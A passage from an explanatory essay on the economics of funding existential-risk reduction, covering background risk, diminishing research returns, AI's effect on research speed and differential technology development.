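| They never strike together | 80% | 10 points | 10 points |
| They are independent | 81% | 9 points | 10 points |
| When one strikes, the other does too half the time | 85% | 5 points | 10 points |
| They always strike together | 90% | 0 points | 10 points |

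Overlap improves humanity's chances, since two catastrophes in the same future are no worse than one, but it makes a project against either risk alone less useful. It also makes the two projects more dependent on each other. When the risks always coincide, a donor who removes one has achieved nothing so far, but has raised the value of removing the other from zero to ten points. (If both catastrophes would come from the same war, preventing the war would deal with them together.)

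For risks of this size, it hardly matters whether they are independent or never coincide, because the difference is only one point in ten. A funder needs to look into correlation only if it has a specific reason to expect a large overlap.

### Surviving the same risk century after century

A background risk of 20 per cent reduces a project's value by a fifth if only survival this century matters. The reduction can be much larger if most of the value lies in the distant future, because humanity must then survive the background risk repeatedly. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a risk of one in 100,000 per thousand years, which would leave humanity a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

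The philosopher David Thorstad works out what this means for funders in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Each century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it:

Value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

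Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value and gives humanity the future that follows, which together are worth v + v(1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r. So:

Value of the project = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low, because the level of risk cancels out. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, which is worth half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries, which is also worth half a century. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. That is an enormous amount of good, but far less than the billions of years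 of civilisation that people often cite in favour of such work.

If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk instead of a fraction of the risk, a higher total risk makes it less valuable. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20 per cent and half a century when r is 2 per cent. Tractability is usually defined by the fraction of a problem solved, but some projects, such as a shelter that protects against one scenario, may remove a fixed number of points.

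Most projects address only one danger. If that danger contributes b to the total risk r, cutting it by a fraction f is worth f × (b ÷ r) × v. The value therefore depends on the danger's share of the total risk, which is why those shares matter so much in Rethink Priorities' fund. If background risk rises while the danger stays the same, its share falls, and work on it becomes less valuable compared with malaria nets.

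In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this to a well-known estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1 per cent in every century, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad replaced only the survival assumption with a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for global health. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the same one-century programme costs $1,800 to $5,000.

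Thorstad points out that, in this model, a higher estimate of total risk weakens the case for work on existential risk, and a lower estimate strengthens it. This is awkward for both sides of the debate, since people who say that humanity is in great danger usually mean to support that work. He adds that a lower background risk might make the remaining risk harder to reduce, which would offset some of the effect.

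A persistently high risk limits the value of reducing it even under more generous assumptions. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and a project cuts it by a tenth in this and every future century, *High risk, low reward* puts the project's value at five-ninths of a century. Economic growth or space settlement might make later centuries more valuable, but a high risk of never reaching them then means a greater expected loss. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent.

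### If the danger passes

Many people who think the current risk is high expect it to fall once humanity learns to control its new power to destroy itself. Thorstad calls this assumption, on which Rethink Priorities' fund also relies, the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. It changes the result completely. If the danger lasts N centuries, most of the value of cutting this century's risk comes from one term:

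f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future

The product f × r is again the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of then surviving the rest of the dangerous period. Thorstad's figures for a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk, in centuries of value, include some of the following:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
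|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and they can expect a long life if they survive it, the person should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have.

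When the dangerous period is short, a high current risk also strengthens the case for reducing that risk by a given fraction. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting a risk of 20 per cent per century by a tenth is about eight times as valuable as cutting a risk of 2 per cent per century by a tenth. The value keeps rising until the risk per century reaches roughly 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts, or 50 per cent for two centuries. Whether believing that current risk is high strengthens or weakens the case for work on existential risk therefore depends mainly on what happens to the risk later.

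In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán modelled other ways risk could decline, assuming that every year has the same value and that a project lowers the risk for one year. With his default settings, the project was about 18 times as valuable in a time of perils as under constant risk. Adding a second dangerous period after the first lowered the project's value by less than a fifth. But when risk declined gradually, the project was only about 5 per cent more valuable than under constant risk. So a funder who believes only that humanity is slowly becoming safer can't count on the large values in the table.

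Thorstad doubts that the total risk will fall sharply. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century and the total at one in six. A more united world might care more about global dangers, but Thorstad argues that unity could raise the importance that several countries attach to extinction by at most twentyfold, because each already contains at least 5 per cent of the world's population. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come from technology. The result also assumes that societies spend as much on safety as they should.

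*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, is strongest where it makes an argument he leaves out, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. Nuclear war can happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a one-time transition. If people survive it, that risk may largely disappear, and a well-behaved system might even help to control other risks. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10 per cent, which is a subjective judgement by its own account. Even a small chance has a large effect on the average. If a funder gives a 5 per cent probability to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, that case alone contributes eight centuries.

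The same reply argues against assuming a single known rate of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 per cent a year, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years, and at a tenth of that rate it has a 37 per cent chance. Someone who finds the two equally credible should therefore put the chance at about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4 per cent, which is far too low. Uncertainty about the rate raises the expected value of projects that remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk, because each point is worth much more if the true rate is low. It doesn't change the value of projects that remove a fixed fraction f of this century's risk, which are worth f centuries at either rate.

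Like the other common inputs, the value of the safe future cancels when a funder compares two projects that prevent extinction this century, but not when the projects' effects fall in different periods. An example of the second case is comparing a lasting defence against asteroids with a one-off effort to make the arrival of advanced AI safer.

### Disasters that leave survivors

If the background catastrophe is extinction, nobody is left to benefit from having avoided another catastrophe. Most disasters, however, leave survivors. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study disasters that destroy part of what people consume and find that background risk makes society willing to pay more to avert any one of them.

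Their simplest example has two periods and two disasters. People consume 1 unit today. Each disaster will certainly strike later unless society averts it, and each halves later consumption, so both together leave a quarter of a unit. Welfare in each period is −1 ÷ consumption, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. If both disasters strike, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

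Suppose society can avert one disaster by giving up a fraction w of its consumption in both periods. Later consumption would then be half a unit before the payment, and total welfare would be −3 ÷ (1 − w). Society would pay at most w = 0.40, which lowers welfare to −5, its level without action. If there had been only one disaster, welfare would be −3 without action and −2 ÷ (1 − w) with it, so society would pay at most w = 0.33.

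The second disaster raises willingness to pay to avert the first because it leaves survivors poorer, so the consumption they keep is worth much more to them. If there is only one disaster, averting it saves half a unit of later consumption and raises later welfare from −2 to −1. If the other disaster will still happen, averting the first saves only a quarter of a unit but raises later welfare from −4 to −2.

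Yet society might still be wrong to avert both. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption. Averting either one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since people would give up 40 per cent of consumption to do it. But welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so the best choice is to avert one. Once one is averted, people are better off in the later period and would give up only 33 per cent of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs. Martin and Pindyck also construct a case with three disasters in which the best one to avert alone is not part of the best combination to avert.

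Removing one extinction risk makes it more worthwhile to remove the next, because more people will be alive to benefit. The opposite holds for disasters that reduce consumption, because removing one leaves people richer and less in need of help. The consumption result requires people to be sufficiently averse to losses when they are poor, meaning that their relative risk aversion must exceed 1 (the example uses 2). At exactly 1 the background disaster would have no effect, and below 1 it would lower willingness to pay.

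Disasters that kill some people fall between these cases. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that lost consumption leaves everyone with a little less, whereas death is a total loss for part of the population. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) estimates that society would give up 10 per cent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the risk of economic collapse from other causes. The risk of pandemics also makes people willing to pay more to protect the economy. A pandemic that kills a few per cent of the population therefore still works like an economic disaster, because nearly everyone survives to experience the poverty that follows.

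Suppose we extend the two-period example so that the background disaster kills some people and halves the consumption of the rest. Each survivor then gains twice as much from averting the other disaster, so the total gain falls only if more than half the population dies. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but a funder should evidently not treat all large background risks the same way. *Extinction risk and longtermism* says that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably not everybody. A high risk of nuclear war might therefore make it more valuable to protect survivors from hunger or disease, while a high risk of extinction from AI would make the same protection less valuable.

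### Extinction risk and impatience

Background risk may also change how much people are willing to spend on any long-term project. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the fear of one's own death with the fear of human extinction. Both give people a reason to consume now, since they may not live to enjoy the benefits of waiting. But people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, who will enjoy what they leave behind, while they can't make up for extinction this way.

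In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the yearly risk of the person's own death. A family that cares about all its generations equally, in a population of constant size, multiplies by 1 − M, so it discounts the future only because of the extinction risk. The more dangerous the world seems, the less such a family will give up today for any later benefit, including a lower risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

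Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular project will lower the risk, they can support it and become more patient at the same time. This exception is large because such projects are meant to lower the risk, so the paradox applies mainly when people think the danger is great and doubt that anything will help. In the model, people's choices depend on the risk they perceive rather than the true risk, so a campaign that raises alarm without offering a credible remedy could backfire. Growiec and Prettner don't test this theoretical result against people's actual behaviour.

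*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by the same economists, treats background risk in a similar way, adding a constant yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI to the rate at which society discounts the future. They judge that the risk from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk that AI might help to reduce. If so, the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes barely affects the value of work on AI, while the risk from AI could considerably reduce the value of work on asteroids.

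The effect on impatience is probably small at the levels of risk that most researchers discuss. A risk of 20 per cent per century is about 0.22 per cent a year, which reduces the weight of a benefit 50 years away by about a tenth. Economists' models of whole economies typically already discount the future by about 5 per cent a year, as Growiec and Prettner note, which reduces that weight by more than nine-tenths. The effect would be large if people expected extinction within a few decades, but then they would have the most reason to support whatever could reduce the danger quickly.

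## How far technology responds to money and talent

Background risk determines how much a given reduction in danger is worth. How much reduction a dollar buys depends, for many dangers, on how readily research produces something that works. Economists would measure this response rate as an elasticity: the percentage increase in technical progress that follows a one per cent increase in spending. It is the product of three smaller elasticities:

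- Money to research = percentage increase in research effort ÷ percentage increase in spending
- Research to results = percentage increase in results ÷ percentage increase in research effort
- Results to use = percentage increase in technology in use ÷ percentage increase in results

Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors raise spending on vaccine research by 10 per cent. Salaries go up, so the field gets only 6 per cent more research. Scientists have already made the easiest discoveries, so results rise by 3 per cent. Manufacturers don't take up every promising vaccine, so the number in use rises by 2.4 per cent. The three elasticities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and the response rate is their product, 0.24. If regulators refused to license any vaccine of this kind, the last elasticity would be zero, and so would the response rate.

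A field with a low response rate can still be a good place to give if it is small, because each dollar makes up a larger share of its spending.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

It is especially hard to estimate how much progress a given amount of research will produce on existential risks, because many of the problems are new. Nobody knows whether finding a reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control would take a thousand researcher-years or a million.

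Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, offers a way to estimate the chance of solving such a problem. He assumes that it has a fixed difficulty, D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D and not at all before then. They don't know D even roughly. As a rule of thumb, there is no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, that they think has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing it. He then spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y:

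Chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

If the problem could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, each doubling of total spending has a 7.5 per cent chance of solving it. The doubling from $1 million to $2 million is as likely to solve the problem as the one from $5 billion to $10 billion, although the second costs five thousand times as much.

If people have spent z without success, they have also learned that the problem is harder than z. The chance that one more dollar solves it is then:

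1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))

The next $1 million has about a 1.4 per cent chance of success after $10 million has been spent without success, and about a 0.04 per cent chance after $1 billion. The chance falls only about thirtyfold while spending rises a hundredfold, because the failures have ruled out the lower difficulties and the model assumes that $10 billion is enough. For a problem that may be impossible, the funder has to multiply these chances by the probability that a solution exists.

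The model fails when people know something definite about the cost. Doubling the funding for a Covid-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because making and delivering billions of doses costs far more. Cotton-Barratt also describes the opposite case, in which a slow but certain method sets an upper limit and the only unknown is whether someone will find a quicker one.

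### Why returns in a whole field are often logarithmic

Most fields contain many problems, some much easier than others. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes that total benefit in such a field grows roughly with the logarithm of total spending, so each doubling of spending adds about the same benefit.

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples shows why. The first problem costs 1 unit to solve, each later problem costs 5 per cent more than the one before, and all are equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first n problems cost 20 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) units in total. With an unlimited supply of such problems, this gives:

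| Total spending | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | |
| 200 | 49 | 13 |
| 400 | 62 | 13 |
| 800 | 76 | 14 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 14 |
| 3,200 | 104 | 14 |

If each problem is 5% harder than the last, difficulty doubles after about 14 problems (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 14.2). Once total spending, z, is well above 20 units, one more unit solves about 20.5 ÷ z problems, so the marginal value of spending is inversely proportional to z. The next problem costs about 6 units when a field has spent 100, and about 81 when it has spent 1,600.

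The problems don't have to be this regular, but Cotton-Barratt's argument does require that their difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several powers of ten, that their benefits have little to do with their difficulty, and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. Under these conditions, about as many problems cost between 10 and 100 units to solve as cost between 100 and 1,000, and solving the second group costs ten times as much for the same total benefit.

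Researchers may not know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 such problems in which they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. After 200 units of effort they have solved 16, compared with 49 if they take the easiest first, and after 1,000 units they have solved 58 instead of 80. In this model, returns diminish more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. The marginal value falls by a factor of about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, rather than 2. He suspects this is partly an artefact, because effort in the model becomes concentrated on fewer and fewer problems, whereas real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

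The historical evidence fits the rule loosely. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, a field should make discoveries at a steady rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. Cotton-Barratt finds something similar in US drug approvals, although these may have other explanations. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, quadrupling the resources doubles the total output, so returns diminish more slowly than under a logarithmic rule. Research on some existential risks is young enough for this difference to matter.

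### Dividing money among risks of unknown tractability

These results lead to a formula for the value of an extra dollar, which Cotton-Barratt writes as:

Marginal value = k × B ÷ z

B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending so far, and k depends on how likely spending is to succeed. These three terms match importance, neglectedness and tractability. In the simplest version, k = p ÷ ln(y ÷ z), where p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches y. The logarithm makes the result insensitive to bad guesses about difficulty. If the solution might take up to ten times what people have already spent, the logarithm is 2.3, and if it might take up to a million times as much, the logarithm is 13.8. With the same p, the second problem is therefore one-sixth as tractable as the first, even though it might be 100,000 times as hard. Tractability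 can still be close to zero if the problem is probably impossible or certainly far from being solved.

B refers to a single year because someone will usually solve a solvable problem eventually, and extra money mainly makes that happen sooner. Solving an existential risk sooner shortens the time humanity is exposed to it. Suppose a new technology would remove a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and the field developing it spends $100 million a year. If other funders don't change their plans, an extra $1 million brings the technology forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. That removes a tenth of a basis point of risk, at a cost of $10 million per basis point. If the field is spending $1 billion a year by the time it succeeds, the same grant brings the technology forward by less than nine hours, and the cost rises to $100 million per basis point.

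The formula also shows how the world should divide its money between two risks. Moving a dollar from one to the other helps only while their marginal values differ, so at the best division:

k₁ × B₁ ÷ z₁ = k₂ × B₂ ÷ z₂

If the two risks are equally tractable, k₁ and k₂ cancel, and spending should be proportional to the size of the risk. Toby Ord calls this the principle of proportionality in *The Precipice*, and also applies it to risks whose tractability nobody can compare. A risk of 10 per cent should then get ten times as much money as a risk of 1 per cent. Ord credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt, whose essay on the theory behind logarithmic returns only conjectures a similar rule for problems of known benefit and unknown difficulty. The rule follows from the equation above only if returns are logarithmic. If returns grow with the square root of spending, spending should be proportional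 to the square of the risk, and the 10 per cent risk should get a hundred times as much.

The principle applies to the world's total spending, so an individual donor shouldn't split a grant in these proportions. If the world has spent $80 million on the 10 per cent risk and $30 million on the 1 per cent risk, the next dollar does nearly four times as much good on the larger risk. A donor should give only to that risk until total spending on it reaches $300 million.

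However, people usually know something about tractability. Experts have studied pandemics and AI risk for years, so it is a strong claim to have no idea which is more tractable. Biologists understand how a virus spreads and broadly what would stop it, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation. AI safety researchers, in contrast, disagree about what the central problem is. A funder who thinks AI risk is a third as tractable as pandemics should reduce its spending on AI relative to pandemics to a third of what the principle recommends.

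But the principle's error is likely to be limited. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a typical problem. If a problem were ten times as tractable, a single doubling would solve all of it, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. If it were a tenth as tractable, a thousandfold increase in resources would solve only a tenth of it. Most problems that people have some plausible way of attacking lie between these extremes, so their tractability varies by up to about a hundredfold. Ord's estimates of the risks span more than a thousandfold, from natural disasters to AI. Proportionality is therefore a reasonable first guess when one risk is vastly larger than another, but a poor guide to choosing between two that differ by a factor of three.

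### How economists estimate the response

Economists who study growth describe research with an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the version named after the economist Charles Jones:

Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is research input, such as the number of scientists, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. Dividing λ by β gives r, the long-run return to research. When technology and research input both grow steadily, technology grows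 r times as fast as research input.

For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, so r is about 0.27. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made a more careful estimate from the same data. They assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. With that value of β, each 25 per cent improvement in technology halves the speed at which a given number of researchers can improve it further. Over the period, research input increased almost thirtyfold and productivity about two and a half times.

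Computer chips show how much fields can differ. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, so ideas became harder to find there too. But transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, which makes r about 5. The two values of r aren't directly comparable, since a chip with 32 times as many transistors isn't 32 times as useful. To compare vaccines with asteroid defence, a funder would need to measure both by the risk they remove, and nobody has such data.

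This function agrees with the logarithmic rule if we measure progress in percentages. If r is 0.32, every doubling of research eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent, whether the economy starts with ten thousand researchers or a million.

A funder deciding on a single grant needs to know λ, the immediate effect of adding researchers, which is much harder to measure than r. Technology and research input both rose steadily over the period, with a correlation of 0.974, so we can't tell from the data whether progress is slow because extra researchers get in each other's way or because the problems have become harder. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three independent ones for separating these two effects. They cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input all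 at once, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

It is also unclear which research to count as input. Better lighting came from research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and semiconductors, and Bloom and colleagues dropped lighting from their study because they couldn't add up all the research behind it. Research on existential risk has the same problem. Progress on pandemic vaccines depends on decades of work in molecular biology that nobody did with pandemics in mind, so a calculation that counts only the pandemic budget will overstate what each dollar achieves.

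### Whether more money brings more researchers

When a field's budget doubles, its research effort may grow by much less. Scientists take years to train, so at first employers mostly compete for the same people. If a one per cent rise in pay attracts s per cent more researchers, the share of a small budget increase that pays for additional researchers is:

s ÷ (1 + s)

The rest raises pay for everyone in the field. If s is 1, half of the increase buys more research, and doubling the budget brings 41 per cent more researchers, each earning 41 per cent more. If s is 3, three-quarters of a small increase buys more research.

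Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He concluded that estimates that ignore this may overstate what such spending achieves by 30 to 50 per cent. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for employers who receive no government money. A large donor funding work on one existential risk could likewise make work on another more expensive, if both need the same machine-learning engineers or virologists.

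Scientists can also change fields, but Kyle Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that moving them even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. He studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. The scientists who pursued these grants appeared to be more productive, though, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

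Both studies concern large, established fields in the United States. A small new field can probably grow for a while without affecting pay, because it needs only a tiny fraction of the world's biologists or programmers. It is more likely to struggle because newcomers are less productive. Erdil and colleagues warn that even dividing spending by wages may not give the true research input, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Donors may therefore sometimes increase research more by funding training or experienced supervisors than by making another grant for salaries.

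### AI as research labour

AI systems now do a growing share of research, which weakens the link between the supply of scientists and the amount of research a donor can buy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked models' time horizons for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

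Progress is slower where nobody can easily check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Designing such tests is a large part of AI safety research, so that field may gain less from AI than other kinds of software work. Naam (2026) adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI does in daily work. He found that the task lengths METR's trend implies at an 80 per cent success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

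Even so, AI's effect on research at the leading companies is large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

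Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of AI progress takes about ten times the labour. AI capabilities depend on algorithms and computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall speed. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has an elasticity of one half, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

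Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration rules out the most pessimistic view of these limits, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented a doubling. The shortage could still slow progress later.

Other sciences have changed less. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spend most of this time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that is about a fifth more work, compared with the tenfold increase that Cotra estimates for Anthropic. Many also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Usage data are consistent with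 this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

When AI speeds up only some stages of a project, the other stages limit the total gain. Suppose a vaccine project takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent on reading, design and analysis and 40 on experiments and trials. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole project takes 46 weeks, a little less than half as long. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would take 40 weeks. Cutting 10 weeks from the experiments would shorten the 100-week project by a tenth, but the 46-week project by more than a fifth. Donors who used to fund scientists with good ideas may now do more by paying for laboratories, animal facilities and trial sites.

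AI also affects when to spend. Cotton-Barratt's comparison between research now and research next year accounts for interest and changes in the cost of research. If AI will cut the cost of a piece of research to a third by next year, a donor who waits can buy three times as much. Waiting makes sense for a danger decades away, but not for one that may arrive within a year or two, or for work such as long clinical trials that AI can't speed up much.

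### Which risks depend most on technology

When the response rate changes slightly, a project's cost-effectiveness changes by roughly that percentage multiplied by the share of the project's benefit that comes through new technology. If nine-tenths of a vaccine programme's benefit comes from better vaccines, a 10 per cent rise in the response rate makes the programme about 9 per cent more cost-effective. The same rise makes a disarmament programme about 1 per cent more cost-effective if a tenth of its benefit comes from better sensors and the rest from negotiation.

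Work on asteroids and pandemics is probably the most sensitive to money and talent. Once engineers can deflect an asteroid, governments have little reason to object, and a vaccine protects people even if their governments distrust one another. Work on nuclear war is probably the least sensitive, because the weapons are old technology and the main obstacle is that states don't want to give them up.

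AI is harder to classify. Finding a way to control a very capable system is a technical problem, so progress on it should be highly sensitive to money and talent. But companies must then adopt the method even if it is expensive or slows them down, and persuading or compelling them to do so is a political problem. Even a purely technical problem can be insensitive to money and talent if researchers have no promising approach to work on, as with supervolcanoes.

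The differences in sensitivity affect how much each risk should get. Consider two risks of equal size and tractability, one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and the other with a sensitivity of 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, the world should divide $100 million equally between them. If the response rate doubles, work on the first becomes 1.87 times as cost-effective and work on the second 1.07 times, and the best division becomes about $64 million and $36 million. (This assumes that faster technology doesn't change the size of either risk, though it may well create dangers as well as protection.)

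AI has sped up research that runs entirely on computers far more than research that needs laboratories. The same progress in AI might therefore double what a dollar buys in computer-based safety research but add only a fifth to what it buys in vaccine research. Two equally technical risks would keep their equal shares of funding if the response rate doubled for both, but a funder who applies the same multiplier to these two fields will spend too little on the computer-based research, unless its results are so hard to check that AI helps little there either.

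## Faster technology as both a source of danger and a protection

The money and talent that speed up vaccine development also speed up methods for engineering viruses. So a funder who knows that more money greatly speeds up research still doesn't know whether this makes the world safer. That depends on how long people face a new danger before they have protection against it.

### How long a danger goes unanswered

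In a hypothetical example, a hazard will arrive in 6 years and the protection against it in 10, so people are exposed for 4 years. If both depend on research alone and all research becomes twice as fast, the hazard arrives in 3 years and the protection in 5, so people are exposed for only 2 years.

Suppose that 4 of the protection's 10 years are approval and deployment, which nobody can speed up. Faster technology halves only the other 6 years, so the protection arrives in 3 + 4 = 7 years and people are still exposed for 4 years. If approval and deployment take 8 of the 10 years, the protection arrives in 1 + 8 = 9 years and people are exposed for 6.

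For a hazard that needs nothing but research, the general rule is:

Exposed period = (protection's research years − hazard's research years) ÷ speed + deployment years

Faster research shortens the exposed period only if the protection needs more research than the hazard does. As research keeps getting faster, the exposed period approaches the deployment time, which is zero in the first case and 8 years in the last.

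| Protection's timetable | Exposed now | All research twice as fast | Only the protection's research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of research | 4 years | 2 years | none |
| 6 of research, 4 of deployment | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 2 of research, 8 of deployment | 4 years | 6 years | 3 years |

If each year of exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 2 per cent over 2 years, 3.9 per cent over 4 and 5.9 per cent over 6.

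Research may also speed up unevenly. AI systems have so far helped more with work whose results are easy to check than with designing safety tests. If research on the hazard doubles in speed but research on the protection speeds up by only a quarter, the hazard arrives in 3 years and the protection in 8. The exposed period rises to 5 years even with no deployment delay.

Natural hazards are simpler. An asteroid won't arrive sooner because engineers work faster, so any speeding up of deflection research shortens the exposed period.

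### Speeding up the protection alone

The last column of the table gives the case for differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. A forum post, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The post announced the paper *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues. The case for differential technology development needs four premises.

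The argument starts from the claim that some technologies make others less dangerous or replace them with something safer. Low-emission energy is a familiar example. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could sort technologies this way, because "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together". Knowing how to alter a virus, for instance, helps both vaccine designers and attackers. But the claim only requires that technologies differ in their balance of harm and benefit. Monitoring sewage for new diseases helps an attacker much less than a better method of making viruses does.

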